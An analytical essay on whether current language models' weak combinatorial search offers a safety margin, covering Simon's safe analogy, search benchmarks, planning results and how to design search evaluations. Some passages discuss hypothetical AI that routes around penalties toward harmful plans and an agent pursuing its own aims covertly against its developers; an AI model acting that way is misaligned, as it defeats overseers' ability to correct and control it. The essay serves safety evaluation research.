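# Whether weak combinatorial search in current AI models provides a safety margin

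## The argument that weak search keeps models safe, and the arithmetic behind it

Combinatorial search means looking for a set or sequence of choices that works among many possible ones. A chess player does it when looking for a winning line, and a mathematician does it when looking for a proof. Large language models are AI systems that write text one fragment (a "token") at a time, and developers now also run them as agents, which operate software and carry out long tasks. Without help, these models have often searched poorly, skipping possibilities, retrying ones that have already failed, and settling for the first decent option. Some harmful outcomes would take an unusual combination of steps, so some people infer that this weakness provides a safety margin, because a model that can't work through many combinations will seldom find the dangerous one.

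This is an inability argument, a case for safety based on the system being unable to do the harm, whatever the system or its user wants. Such arguments are attractive because they avoid the harder question of motives. But they stop holding once the model gains the missing ability, and a model's abilities change with each round of training and with the software around it. Anyone who relies on an inability argument therefore needs to know how large the safety margin is and what it depends on.

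### A safe with ten dials

Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagined a safe whose lock has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. The search space, or the set of all possible combinations, has 100¹⁰ members, and only one opens the safe. Someone searching blindly will try about half of them on average, or fifty billion billion. If the lock is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the searcher can solve the dials one at a time, with about fifty tries on each, and open the safe after about five hundred. The clicks make a practically impossible search trivial, even though the number of combinations is the same.

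This safe illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. With *b* options at each of *d* steps, the search space contains *b* to the power *d* sequences. The door is a verifier, an easy way to check whether a finished attempt succeeded. The click is partial feedback, a signal that a step was right before the whole combination is complete. A systematic searcher works through the settings without skipping or repeating any, or losing their place.

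Simon thought that human problem solving in general was a mixture of trial and error and selectivity. Someone who wants to prove a theorem, for example, starts from the axioms, tries transformations that the rules allow, drops some paths and pushes others further. He thought the selectivity came from feedback on the paths already tried and from previous experience with similar problems. Both sources matter a good deal for the safety argument.

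### Where a language model can do its searching

A language model can search inside its network, in the text it writes, or with an outside program. Weakness at one kind of search doesn't imply weakness at the others, and claims that "models can't search" often don't specify which kind.

To produce a single token, the model sends its input once through a fixed stack of layers. In Shaastra's interview *The future of AI is not LLMs*, Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, said that AI used to be "all about search" and that deep learning replaced that with computation "with a fixed number of layers". Any comparison of alternatives within a single pass has to fit into those layers, and the number of layers is the same for easy and hard problems.

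Written reasoning loosens this limit because the text serves as working memory. The model can write down a possibility, follow it for a few steps, and go back if it fails. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares models that write out only the finished route through a maze with models that first write out a search for the route. The two did about equally well on small mazes. On larger mazes, the models that wrote out the search did better, and their lead grew with the size of the maze. This suggests that models can learn during training to solve small problems without writing out a search, but need to write one out for larger problems.

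Researchers can deliberately train models to do this kind of written search. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) took a language model trained only on board games and trained it further on search trees flattened into text. In one chess position, the model at first ranked a losing or drawing move highest. It then wrote out its three best candidates one step further and switched to the only winning move. The researchers call this internal search, and the model played better as they let it write out wider and deeper trees.

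In their other method, external search, a conventional program keeps track of the branches so that none gets lost. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible moves, mostly exploring branches that have done well so far but occasionally visiting others. The model judges which moves look promising and how good the resulting position is. The program also mixes some uniformly random choices into the model's preferences, so the search sometimes tries moves that the model rates low and would otherwise never consider.

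*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) applies the approach to agents, where the search must account for an outside environment's responses as well as the model's text. In searches of this type, according to *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a reward signal guides the program through one task only and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. This complicates certifying a model as a weak searcher, because the same model may be a strong searcher when run inside a different program.

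### The argument and its premises

The argument seems to have no canonical statement. The following is a reconstruction from remarks by people who hold something close to it, and from older writing that approaches the same idea from the opposite side:

1. Some harms require a rare combination of actions. Of all the sequences open to the system, very few lead to the harm.
2. Current models search through combinations poorly.
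3. So current models will seldom find the combinations that lead to the harm.

The safety margin is the gap between the search that the harm requires and the search that the system can carry out, counted in attempts or steps. The second premise, that models search weakly, has some experimental support. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Failing to Explore* that models up to GPT-5 mostly did worse than search programs only a few lines long. The first premise, that the harm requires extensive search, is usually just assumed, and its meaning depends on whether a user directs the model towards the harm, an agent meets a harmful shortcut while pursuing an assigned goal, or an agent pursues aims of its own.

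LeCun made an earlier, similar argument about malicious users when he spoke to TIME in January 2024. He said that language models "can't plan anything other than things they've been trained on", and that because they "can't invent new things", whatever they tell a would-be attacker is already on Google. He cited a report by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which in his reading found that the systems of that time made it no easier to devise recipes for bioweapons. He was talking about the models of early 2024, and he added that future systems are "a different story".

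Even for the models LeCun had in mind, this version of the argument is weak because it leaves out the user. A user brings knowledge, can often judge whether a partial result looks right, and can ask again, so what matters is how well the user and model search together. The argument also doesn't cover harmful routes that are already public, because finding them takes no combinatorial search. LeCun answers that case separately, by arguing that the model adds nothing to what a search engine offers.

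When an agent has an ordinary assignment, nobody is looking for harm, but the agent looks for any way to complete the task, and some ways may do damage. Eliezer Yudkowsky described the mechanism in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the wiki Arbital. In his example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy and catch it planning to administer heroin. They add a penalty for heroin, and it turns to cocaine. They penalise all known drugs, and it considers inventing a new one. They penalise the AI for giving drugs, and it considers paying humans to do it. Each new plan is the one most similar to the last that the penalties don't yet cover.

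The example requires a system that searches in some way, so that it moves on when something blocks its first choice, and a rich domain, meaning one too complicated for anyone to list all the near neighbours of a forbidden act. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich, because a programmer who wants to keep a player out of the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none of them amounts to the same move. Almost no domain outside such games is simple enough to check this way.

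Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment that sensible developers wouldn't build a system that maximises one thing minus a list of penalties, because such a design looks doomed for many other reasons. He may well be right, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that design. Any agent that tries something else when a step fails will encounter similar steps. This is a problem for the first premise of the weak-search argument, because even if one particular harm, specified in advance, may correspond to a single sequence in billions, a great many sequences may complete the task and do some kind of damage on the way.

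Weak search looks most protective against an agent that pursues its own aims against its developers' wishes. Such an agent would probably need a long plan, and it couldn't rehearse much of it because a failed attempt might expose it. It would therefore have to do most of the searching without feedback from the world. The best-known argument in this area is related to the weak-search argument. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that the real world is too chaotic for very elaborate long-term strategies to be worthwhile. They claim that beyond some horizon, a superior planner predicts no better than a simple rule of thumb, and that people who use AI for short-term work can compete with an AI that has long-term plans.

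This claim is about the world rather than how well models search, so if it is true, it will stay true when models get better at searching, unlike the weak-search argument. But it covers fewer risks. Barak and Edelman expect AI systems to overtake humans in many technical fields, including hacking. Their argument is about long-term strategy, so it gives no protection against a damaging combination of eight steps that takes an afternoon.

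Another page by Yudkowsky, *Context disaster*, comes closest to the weak-search argument, but it describes how safety could be lost as search improves. It concerns the hope that if an AI system behaves well while it is weak, developers can conclude that it will keep behaving well. One way this could fail is labelled "more options, more problems". A system whose goal is to produce smiles may at first have no better method than making people happy. Later, with the same goal, it becomes able to find stranger plans, and the plan that scores highest no longer has anything to do with happiness.

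Someone who trusts in weak search is relying on the early part of that story, when the system can reach only a narrow set of plans and doesn't find the bad ones. Yudkowsky would presumably agree, but add that this shows little about what happens later. He compares it to drawing samples from one barrel to learn about another, when the draws give a statistical guarantee only about the first. A clean record from a model that searched badly is a set of draws from the first barrel, so it gives no such guarantee once search improves, whatever the source of the improvement.

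### How much the margin shrinks

Suppose the safe has eight dials with twenty settings each, representing a task with eight steps and twenty options at each step. One of the 20⁸ (2.56 × 10¹⁰) combinations opens the door. A systematic search will need about 12.8 billion tries on average, which takes around 400 years at one try per second.

Small changes to the conditions have large effects:

| Conditions | Calculation | Tries |
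| --- | --- | --- |
| One working combination, no feedback, no knowledge | 20⁸ | 25.6 billion at most |
| One click when the first four dials are right | 2 × 20⁴ | 320,000 at most |
| A click at every dial | 8 × 20 | 160 at most |
| No clicks, but knowledge narrows each dial to two settings | 2⁸ | 256 at most |
| The same knowledge, and a click at every dial | 8 × 2 | 16 at most |
| No clicks and no knowledge, but a million working combinations | 20⁸ ÷ 10⁶ | about 25,600 on average |

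At one try per second, 160 tries take less than three minutes and 256 take a little over four. The huge number in the first row therefore depends on three further premises: there is no partial feedback, the searcher has no useful prior knowledge, and few routes lead to the harm. People who cite the number rarely state these premises. If any one of them fails badly enough, most of the margin disappears, even though the search space stays the same size.

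Partial feedback is common in practice. Simon explained its effect with a parable of two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who are often interrupted while building watches of a thousand parts. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, so an interruption destroys only the subassembly he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus takes about four thousand times as long as Hora to finish a watch. In problem solving, Simon wrote, a partial result that someone can recognise as progress plays the role of the subassembly. Examples include a program that compiles and a password that works. As the second row of the table shows, one such checkpoint halfway through reduces the number of tries from 25.6 billion to 320,000.

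Some tasks withhold all useful feedback, and JafariRaviz and colleagues deliberately built one. The model proposes true-or-false values for a set of variables and receives only a count of the hidden conditions those values meet. The condition that carries most of the score depends on *k* variables that appear in no other condition, so the score contains no information about them until all *k* are right at once. A random guess gets all *k* right with probability 1 in 2ᵏ, or about one in a million for twenty variables. Weak search would provide a real safety margin against a harm with this structure. To claim that margin for an actual harm, someone would have to show that its early stages look the same whether or not they are on track to succeed.

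Prior knowledge seldom narrows each dial to exactly two settings. It is more natural to give the model some probability *q* of choosing the right option at each step, so that it gets all eight right with probability *q*⁸. With pure guessing, *q* is one in twenty, and the model succeeds on average once in 25.6 billion attempts. At one in two, it succeeds once in 256 attempts, and at four in five, about once in six. Once *q* is known, the number of options doesn't affect the result, so an analyst who counts twenty branches at every step learns little about how hard the task is for a model that ignores eighteen of them. Simon warned in a footnote that the safe example may exaggerate how much the clicks save, because it treats all arrangements as equally probable.

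The number of routes is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. In a rich domain, variants of a harmful plan will often work too, which is easy to overlook when the plan is described in detail as a single sequence. A million working routes in a space of 25.6 billion sequences is about one in 25,600, so nearly every sequence still fails and the harm still counts as rare.

The arithmetic also shows that the second premise, that models search poorly, matters only when the space is small enough for a competent searcher to cover but too large for the model at hand. In the blind case, even a flawless search program would need 12.8 billion tries on average, so the protection comes from the number of tries required. When 16 tries are enough, even a bad searcher succeeds. Poor search can make a difference with 256 sequences, which a short program runs through in an instant but a model that loses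 its place after thirty may never finish. In this range, however, somebody can make up for the model's poor search with a notebook or a few lines of code.

The size of any safety margin also depends on how the search is weak. A searcher who forgets every past guess and guesses afresh each time needs 25.6 billion tries on average, twice the 12.8 billion a systematic searcher needs. A searcher who never tries certain options may search forever if the right combination contains one of them. "Poor search" can refer to either defect, but the second provides a much larger safety margin.

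### The objection from learned heuristics

Skilled agents mostly discover things using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that suggest what to try first. The argument so far leaves these out and treats discovery as covering a space of possibilities. An experienced mechanic listens to the engine and tries two or three things instead of going through every combination of faults. A trained model has absorbed an enormous number of heuristics, so it could be very bad at enumeration and still be good at finding things. In that case, the second premise would be true but the conclusion wouldn't follow.

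Researchers can test this objection in chess by removing the search and measuring how well the system still plays. Schultz and colleagues estimated playing strength in Elo points, the usual rating scale for chess. A plain tree search with no learned knowledge, running 100 simulations per move, scored 805. Their language model scored 2923 without search, by rating the legal moves in each position and playing the best one. With 2,000 simulations per move added, it scored 3209. They caution that the ratings of the versions that search are not accurate, since those versions are too slow for the fast games that anchor the scale, but the gaps are wide enough to allow for some error. The model without search rated more than 2,000 points above the plain tree search, which used only a small amount of search, and adding search to the already very strong model raised its rating by about 300 points.

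In the safe analogy, the model's *q* was high at nearly every move. An evaluator who tested only its ability to enumerate chess positions would have learned almost nothing about how well it plays.

Defenders of the margin can reasonably reply that heuristics are learned from earlier examples, so they help least when a combination is unlike anything in training. Simon observed that people, too, are likely to need more trial and error when a problem is more difficult and novel. The chess model supports this reply. It learned to rate moves from the verdicts of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that searches heavily, so its ability to rate moves is largely the stored result of searches that Stockfish had already run. No such stored results exist for a harmful combination that nobody has looked for.

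This reply fails if "unlike anything in training" means only that the exact situation is new. About 10% of the positions that the model met in its test games had appeared in its training data, and between moves 20 and 50 virtually none had, yet it played those middle stretches well. In randomly generated positions that would never arise in normal play, the move it rated best was legal 99.6% of the time, although this measures its grasp of the rules and not the quality of its moves. The regularities it had learned carried over to new positions because every chess position obeys the same rules. The reply requires a stronger kind of novelty, where those regularities stop holding and the model's sense of what looks promising misleads it.

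That kind of novelty surely exists, but it rarely extends to a whole plan. A combination can be new while most of its steps are routine, and then the model only has to search over the steps that aren't. Suppose that six of the eight steps are familiar and the model gets each of them right nine times in ten, while at the other two it can only guess among twenty options. It will complete the sequence about once in 750 attempts. If its habits instead steer it away from the right option at those two steps, so that it picks each only once in a hundred times, it will need about 19,000 attempts. Both figures rest on assumptions that favor the defender: attempts are independent, only one route works and there is no partial feedback. Even so, they are far below 25.6 billion, which applies only if the model is guessing at all eight steps.

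## How to measure the search a model does in its own reasoning

The probabilities in the last example are only illustrative. To measure a model's own search, researchers give it problems that require search, withhold code, notes and outside programs, and record how its success changes as the problems get harder. Users and agents normally have those aids, so the result understates what a deployed system can do. Corrections for repeated attempts, tools and further training still have to start from this result.

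*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines search as a process in which both the next step and when to stop depend on what has been found so far. By this definition, a long answer may involve no search, just as reciting the alphabet takes 26 steps but involves no choices. Some of the best-known evidence that models search badly comes from tasks that are more like recitation than they appear.

### Search within a single pass

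In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network that underlies language models, on a single task. The network received a list of one-way connections between numbered points, a start and a goal, and had to name the next point on a path from start to goal without writing anything down first. They graded each problem's difficulty by its lookahead, which is roughly how many steps ahead the network must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

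The network's performance depended heavily on its training examples. Randomly generated graphs mostly need a lookahead of one or two steps. A network trained on them did badly on graphs that needed five, although its training had included some. The researchers then generated graphs in which every lookahead was equally common and no shortcut worked. After training on 883 million of these graphs, a six-layer network solved almost every test graph of up to 41 points.

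They also worked out how the network did this. For each point, the network keeps a set of the points that can be reached from it, and each layer merges these sets. If point 1 leads to point 3, and point 3 leads to point 5, then point 5 joins the set for point 1. Because each layer merges sets that earlier layers have already merged, the sets can double in size at every layer, and a few layers can in principle cover dozens of steps.

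This method was hard to learn on larger graphs. The researchers trained 14 copies of an eight-layer network at each graph size, each from a different random starting point, and the fraction that learned the task fell to nearly zero as the graphs grew. Bigger networks didn't help much. They reached a mediocre solution sooner, but their size had no clear relation to how much training they needed to find the good one. The researchers also let the networks write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backs up to the last fork. Three layers were then enough, but the task was still harder to learn on larger graphs.

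These networks were tiny, and Saparov and colleagues accept that much larger ones, or other ways of training, might do better. More recent evidence suggests that single-pass search is still shallow. *Think Fast* (2026) tested frontier models without written reasoning and found that the best could reliably follow five or six lookups in a row, each depending on the one before. Searching a branching structure of the same depth should be at least as hard, because a chain of lookups has no branches to choose between. Models do seem to be weak at this kind of search, but the weakness protects only against systems that answer without writing out any reasoning.

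### Why a careless searcher looks perfect and then collapses

A model that reasons in writing can, at least in principle, keep track of what it has already tried. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) defines an exploration as systematic if the problem allows every step, at least one solution is reached, and every step helps either to reach a solution or to rule out a dead end. It calls any other exploration wandering. By this strict standard, someone who solves a puzzle but tries one failed idea twice has wandered.

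The models had to reason in a fixed format so that a program could compare each step with a correct trace. Their mistakes fell into eight types. A model may step outside the problem, skip part of it, or backtrack to the wrong branching point. It may revisit a state it has already explored or get stuck in a loop. It may also work from an outdated state, miscalculate, or give a final answer that contradicts its own working.

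One task was the 24 game, in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. For 12, 13, 2 and 8, the answer is 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which makes 19, before it found a solution. QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, repeated the same loop ninety times until it reached its token limit.

Lu and colleagues use a simple formula to show what such carelessness does to the chance of success. The model searches a tree that forks in two at every level, looking for any one of several targets at the bottom:

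p = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

Here *p* is the probability of finding at least one target, *d* is the depth of the tree, *m* is the number of targets, and *q* is the probability that the model remembers both branches at a fork. (In the safe example, *q* was instead the probability of picking the right option.) The model can still reach a given target with probability q^(d−1), so it loses that target with probability 1 − q^(d−1). It loses all *m* targets with probability (1 − q^(d−1))^m, so it finds at least one with probability p = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

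Suppose the model forgets a branch at one fork in ten, so that *q* is 0.9:

| Depth | Success with one target | Success with 20 targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 14% | 94% |
| 40 | 1.6% | 28% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 4% |

The same error rate produces both columns. With twenty targets, the model can lose most of them and still find one, so the search will look flawless to an evaluator who stops at depth 10. The drop comes when the average number of surviving targets falls below one, at a depth of about 29 here. Adding targets only postpones the drop, and each doubling of their number adds only about six or seven levels. The single-target column shows the decline from the start.

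The formula makes the searcher look worse than it is by treating every omission as the loss of the branch that leads to the target, although a random omission would drop the other branch half the time. It also overstates the searcher's ability by treating the targets as independent, when several may be on the same branch and be lost together. Finally, it assumes the model can make as many moves as it needs. At depth 20 that is more than 20 million moves, far more than a model can write in one answer, so without helpful feedback a real model would run out of room long before its omissions mattered.

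For their main measurement, Lu and colleagues asked six reasoning models to list every distinct ordering of a set of items, some of which were identical. As the number of orderings grew, all six models found a smaller share of them. The share fell sooner for the smaller models and later for the strongest two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. Someone looking for a harmful combination doesn't need to find every one, but the share is still relevant because it would be the model's chance of listing the dangerous ordering if that ordering were chosen at random. The models tested were all available by the spring of 2025.

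### Searching for something hidden

In those tasks, the model has all the information from the beginning. JafariRaviz and colleagues instead hid the information, so the model had to learn about its surroundings through a limited number of queries. They scored the model by the best result it found, as a fraction of the best possible result.

In HillSearch, the model names a position between 0 and 10 and learns the height of a hidden curve there. The curve has one narrow peak of height 20 and seven decoy peaks no higher than 5. In TreeSearch, the model explores a tree of 772 nodes with hidden rewards and may query only the neighbours of nodes it has already visited. Half of the branches at the root are traps, where rewards rise quickly and then stall. The other half start low and climb steadily to the highest rewards.

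MaxSatSearch is the task with true-or-false variables and a hidden condition, called the gold clause, that matters most to the score. In the main experiment, the gold clause depended on four of the 15 variables, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of satisfying it. It was worth 80 of the 120 points, so a run that missed it could score at most a third of the total.

The short program that serves as the baseline for HillSearch spends 80% of its queries on points scattered over the whole range and the rest near the best point so far. The TreeSearch program picks its next node at random but favours those whose parents had high rewards. The one for MaxSatSearch makes random guesses for half its budget, then takes the best guess and changes one variable at a time. With 48 queries, the average scores were:

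| Task | Short program | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini, reasoning on | GPT-5, four runs of 12 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HillSearch | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| TreeSearch | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| MaxSatSearch | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The models had plenty of chances on MaxSatSearch, where 48 random guesses would hit the gold clause at least once about 95% of the time. A close look at the failures of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed that it changed only a few variables between guesses, so it kept trying near-copies of its first attempt. On HillSearch it spent most of its queries around a decoy, and on TreeSearch it followed whichever branch it had entered to the end, whether or not it was a good one.

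The table can't settle how well frontier reasoning models search, because only three models ran with reasoning switched on: Qwen3-8B (capped at 2,048 reasoning tokens), GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 ran at minimal reasoning effort. Switching reasoning on lowered GPT-5-mini's average score on every task but raised GPT-5-nano's HillSearch score from 0.31 to 0.48, so it isn't clear whether it would help or hurt a stronger model. GPT-5 showed some search ability even at minimal effort. Its average of 0.78 on MaxSatSearch is possible only if it hit the gold clause in about two-thirds of its runs or more.

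The last column shows the best outcome when the same 48 queries were split among several independent runs. Splitting can't help an ideal searcher, because a single run could make all the same queries and would also remember the answers. Yet it helped the models in most cases. Four short runs raised GPT-5 on TreeSearch from 0.63 to 0.94, almost matching the program, and GPT-5-nano on HillSearch from 0.31 to 0.74. Exceptions included GPT-5 on MaxSatSearch, where three or four runs did slightly worse than one.

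This matters for the safety margin because it helps show whether restarting the search could improve the result. Restarting doesn't help a model that never tries certain options, but a model that gets stuck on its first idea may start with a different one next time. Most of these models seem to have been stuck on their first idea. The researchers also replaced Qwen2.5-7B's history with periodic summaries that identified the regions it had neglected. Its HillSearch score rose from 0.33 to as much as 0.62, although the summaries contained no new observations.

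*Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness with a different kind of feedback. The model explores a hidden tree, and each node it visits returns a noisy estimate of how well a random walk from there would do. On trees six levels deep, with eight goals among the 64 endpoints, Qwen3-8B did about as well as a program that picks unexplored nodes at random, and its thinking mode did worse. Qwen3-8B is also a small model, and training it on records of good searches narrowed the gap.

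### What the puzzle collapse measured

The most widely discussed evidence of a collapse comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made harder one piece at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, the player ferries pairs of actors and agents across a river without leaving any actor near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

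On each puzzle, accuracy fell towards zero beyond some size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write shorter reasoning, although most of their token allowance was unused. Putting the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt made almost no difference.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus, raised two objections that hold up. First, River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Second, the Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so at about ten tokens per move, a complete answer exceeds a 64,000-token limit at around 12 or 13 disks. Several models handled 15 disks when asked for a short program that prints the moves, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

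Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the impossible crossings and the towers of more than 12 disks. The models still fail at seven or eight disks, and output limits can't explain why. Eight disks take 255 moves, well within the limit, and the models typically made their first illegal move around move 40. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes before the limit and suggests that models choose to stop early. That fits the shortened answers but not the illegal moves.

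*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that no single answer had to be long. On the Tower of Hanoi, the model still began to fail at about eight disks. On River Crossing, however, it reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. Its hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three. Difficulty depended on how few sequences of crossings would work, and the number of passengers hardly mattered.

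The River Crossing failures from six pairs up were entirely an artefact. The Tower of Hanoi failures at eight disks were real, but they were probably not failures of search, because a simple rule gives the correct next move at every point. The model only has to apply that rule hundreds of times without a mistake. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete the 31 moves for five disks about 73% of the time and the 255 moves for eight disks about 8% of the time.

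*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this reading. Its experiment asks for the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks labelled in random order so that the model can't rely on a memorised solution. Accuracy falls as the number of requested moves grows, following the curve expected if small random errors accumulate. Shojaee and colleagues counter that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of words. This doesn't settle the matter, because a model can make mistakes even when it always writes its most likely next word.

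Slips in execution and forgotten branches both multiply with length and produce much the same curve, so an evaluator can't tell them apart from the curve alone. *BeyondBench* (2025) offers a partial way to separate them. Accuracy declined steadily on arithmetic and sorting but dropped suddenly on Sudoku and N-Queens, a puzzle about placing chess queens so that none attacks another. Models got 80 to 90% of four-by-four Sudokus right but less than 10% of nine-by-nine ones. The contrast with arithmetic and sorting suggests a real difficulty with backtracking, but the step from 16 cells to 81 is so large that almost any decline would look sudden.

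### Planning problems that newer models now solve

Classical planning is a better domain for measuring search, because researchers have spent decades building programs to solve planning problems. Each problem lists the objects, the permitted actions, the initial state and the goal, and the solver must find a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. For example, given trucks, packages and roads between cities, it must work out which truck carries which package where. A checker can verify any proposed plan automatically.

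*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (July 2025) compared nine models with an established planner called Fast Downward, and its finding that even the best model didn't plan robustly is now out of date. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight domains from a recent planning competition, and they later extended the study to a 2026 model. The models had no tools, and the planners had 30 minutes per problem. In a further test, the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a planner but prevents a language model from using what it associates with those names.

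| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, scrambled names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

A lead of 11 problems out of 360 is best treated as a tie. The change since GPT-4.1 matters more. Older models failed on puzzles with five blocks, and these problems have up to 477. Older models also couldn't keep a short plan valid, while newer ones produced valid plans of several hundred steps, and GPT-5 produced one with 1,729. Language models used to fail completely when names were scrambled, but scrambling now lowers the best model's score by only about 6%. A weak-search argument based on those older failures applies to models that few people still use.

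Gemini 3.1 Pro still trails the best planner in some domains. In Sokoban, where one careless push can leave a box stuck for good, it solved 15 of the 45 problems and the best planner solved 22. In Rovers, which involves scheduling vehicles with limited resources, it solved 16 and the best planner solved 34. It excelled in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats. In its reasoning on the block puzzles, for example, it often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch, which always works and requires hardly any search. So the result shows that the model can find plans, which is what matters for safety, but not how much it searched.

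Familiarity explains some but not all of the performance. Even with scrambled names, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly recognised four of the eight domains from their structure. In the other four, which it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems than with ordinary names.

The planning results are compatible with those of JafariRaviz and colleagues, because in a planning problem the model is given all the relevant facts at the start. A model may be good at working through a known set of rules and still be poor at deciding where to look when important facts are hidden. An evaluator therefore has to ask which of these two tasks the harm in question resembles.

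### Building a test

A suitable test needs a difficulty setting that changes the amount of search and nothing else. The trees used by Kim and colleagues come close, with separate settings for the number of branches at each fork, the depth and the number of goals. Puzzle size alone is a poor substitute for such a setting, because a large puzzle can be easier than a small one. In random satisfiability puzzles, where the solver must find true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions, difficulty depends on the ratio of conditions to variables. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) reports that, for puzzles with three variables per condition, a standard solver makes the most branching decisions at a ratio of about 4.26. When the ratio is much lower, solutions are easy to find, and when it is much higher, the solver quickly reaches contradictions.

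The target should be hidden and, in at least some versions of the test, unique. With a single target, the formula from Lu and colleagues reduces to q^(d−1), and the evaluator can estimate *q* from two depths. If a model succeeds 73% of the time at depth 4 and 48% at depth 8, then *q* is about 0.9, and it should succeed about 39% of the time at depth 10. If it does much better than that, it is using knowledge or feedback that the formula ignores, and the evaluator should not extend the curve to greater depths. The evaluator can then add targets to see how many working routes it takes to hide the weakness.

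Misleading early rewards, such as the decoy peaks and trap branches, distinguish a model that explores from one that follows the first promising lead. They also make the test harder than many real tasks, where early progress usually leads toward a solution. An evaluator should therefore also run the same problems without the traps, and use scores from the versions with traps only for harmful tasks shown to contain similar dead ends.

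Two simple programs should run alongside the model under the same budget, one that guesses at random and one that searches sensibly. If random guessing does as well as the sensible program, the problem doesn't reward search, and the model's score doesn't measure its ability to search. If both programs fail while the model succeeds, the model is probably relying on knowledge from training. The clearest evidence of weak search comes from problems that the sensible program solves and the model doesn't.

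When a test is used to judge a safety margin, the dangerous errors are those that make a model look weaker than it is, and several of them can be detected. If an answer breaks off with a remark that the pattern continues, that suggests the model reached an output limit or chose to stop. If every model starts to fail at exactly the same puzzle size, the puzzles may have become unsolvable, so researchers should check each one with a conventional solver beforehand. If a model fails just as early when the prompt contains the method, the test is measuring how well it carries out steps rather than how well it searches. Low scores from a model with its reasoning switched off or capped apply only to that setting.

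A high score can also overstate a model's ability to search. A model that gets perfect results at every depth tested may still fail at greater depths, and a sharp drop in its score when names are changed suggests that it had recognised the problem. Final answers alone don't show whether the model took a shortcut. In an interactive test, the list of queries it made is better evidence than its written account, which Lu and colleagues found can contradict its conclusion.

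A score of zero needs the most care because it is the result people would most like to base a safety case on. A model with a true success rate of 1.6%, the figure for a single target at depth 40, will fail all 100 independent trials about one time in five. A run of 100 failures is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

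## How to count repeated attempts

A test like this gives a model's success rate for a single attempt. Few users stop after one attempt, and a widely used model makes millions of them. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *N* of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability *P* of at least one success is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For a *p* of one in a million, this gives:

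| Attempts | Average number of successes | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 5 million | 5 | 99.3% |

A million attempts produce one success on average, but some sets of a million contain two or three, and 37% contain none.

Solving the formula for *N* gives the number of weak attempts needed to match one good search: N = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p). In Lu and colleagues' formula, a searcher that misses one branch in ten finds a single target at depth 40 only 1.6% of the time. If it misses different branches on each attempt, it has a 50% chance of finding the target in 42 attempts and a 95% chance in about 180.

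Repetition makes up for carelessness much better than for ignorance. This careless searcher needs 11% more attempts for each extra level of depth, so with ten times as many attempts it can go about 22 levels deeper. A searcher that guesses among twenty options at every level needs twenty times as many attempts for each extra level, so ten times as many aren't enough to go even one level deeper.

### Attempts that share a blind spot

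Imagine two models that each solve 1% of a set of tasks on the first attempt. One has a 1% chance at every task. The other always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the rest. After 100 attempts at each task, the first model will have solved about 63% of the tasks and the second 1%. An evaluator who allows one attempt per task can't tell these models apart.

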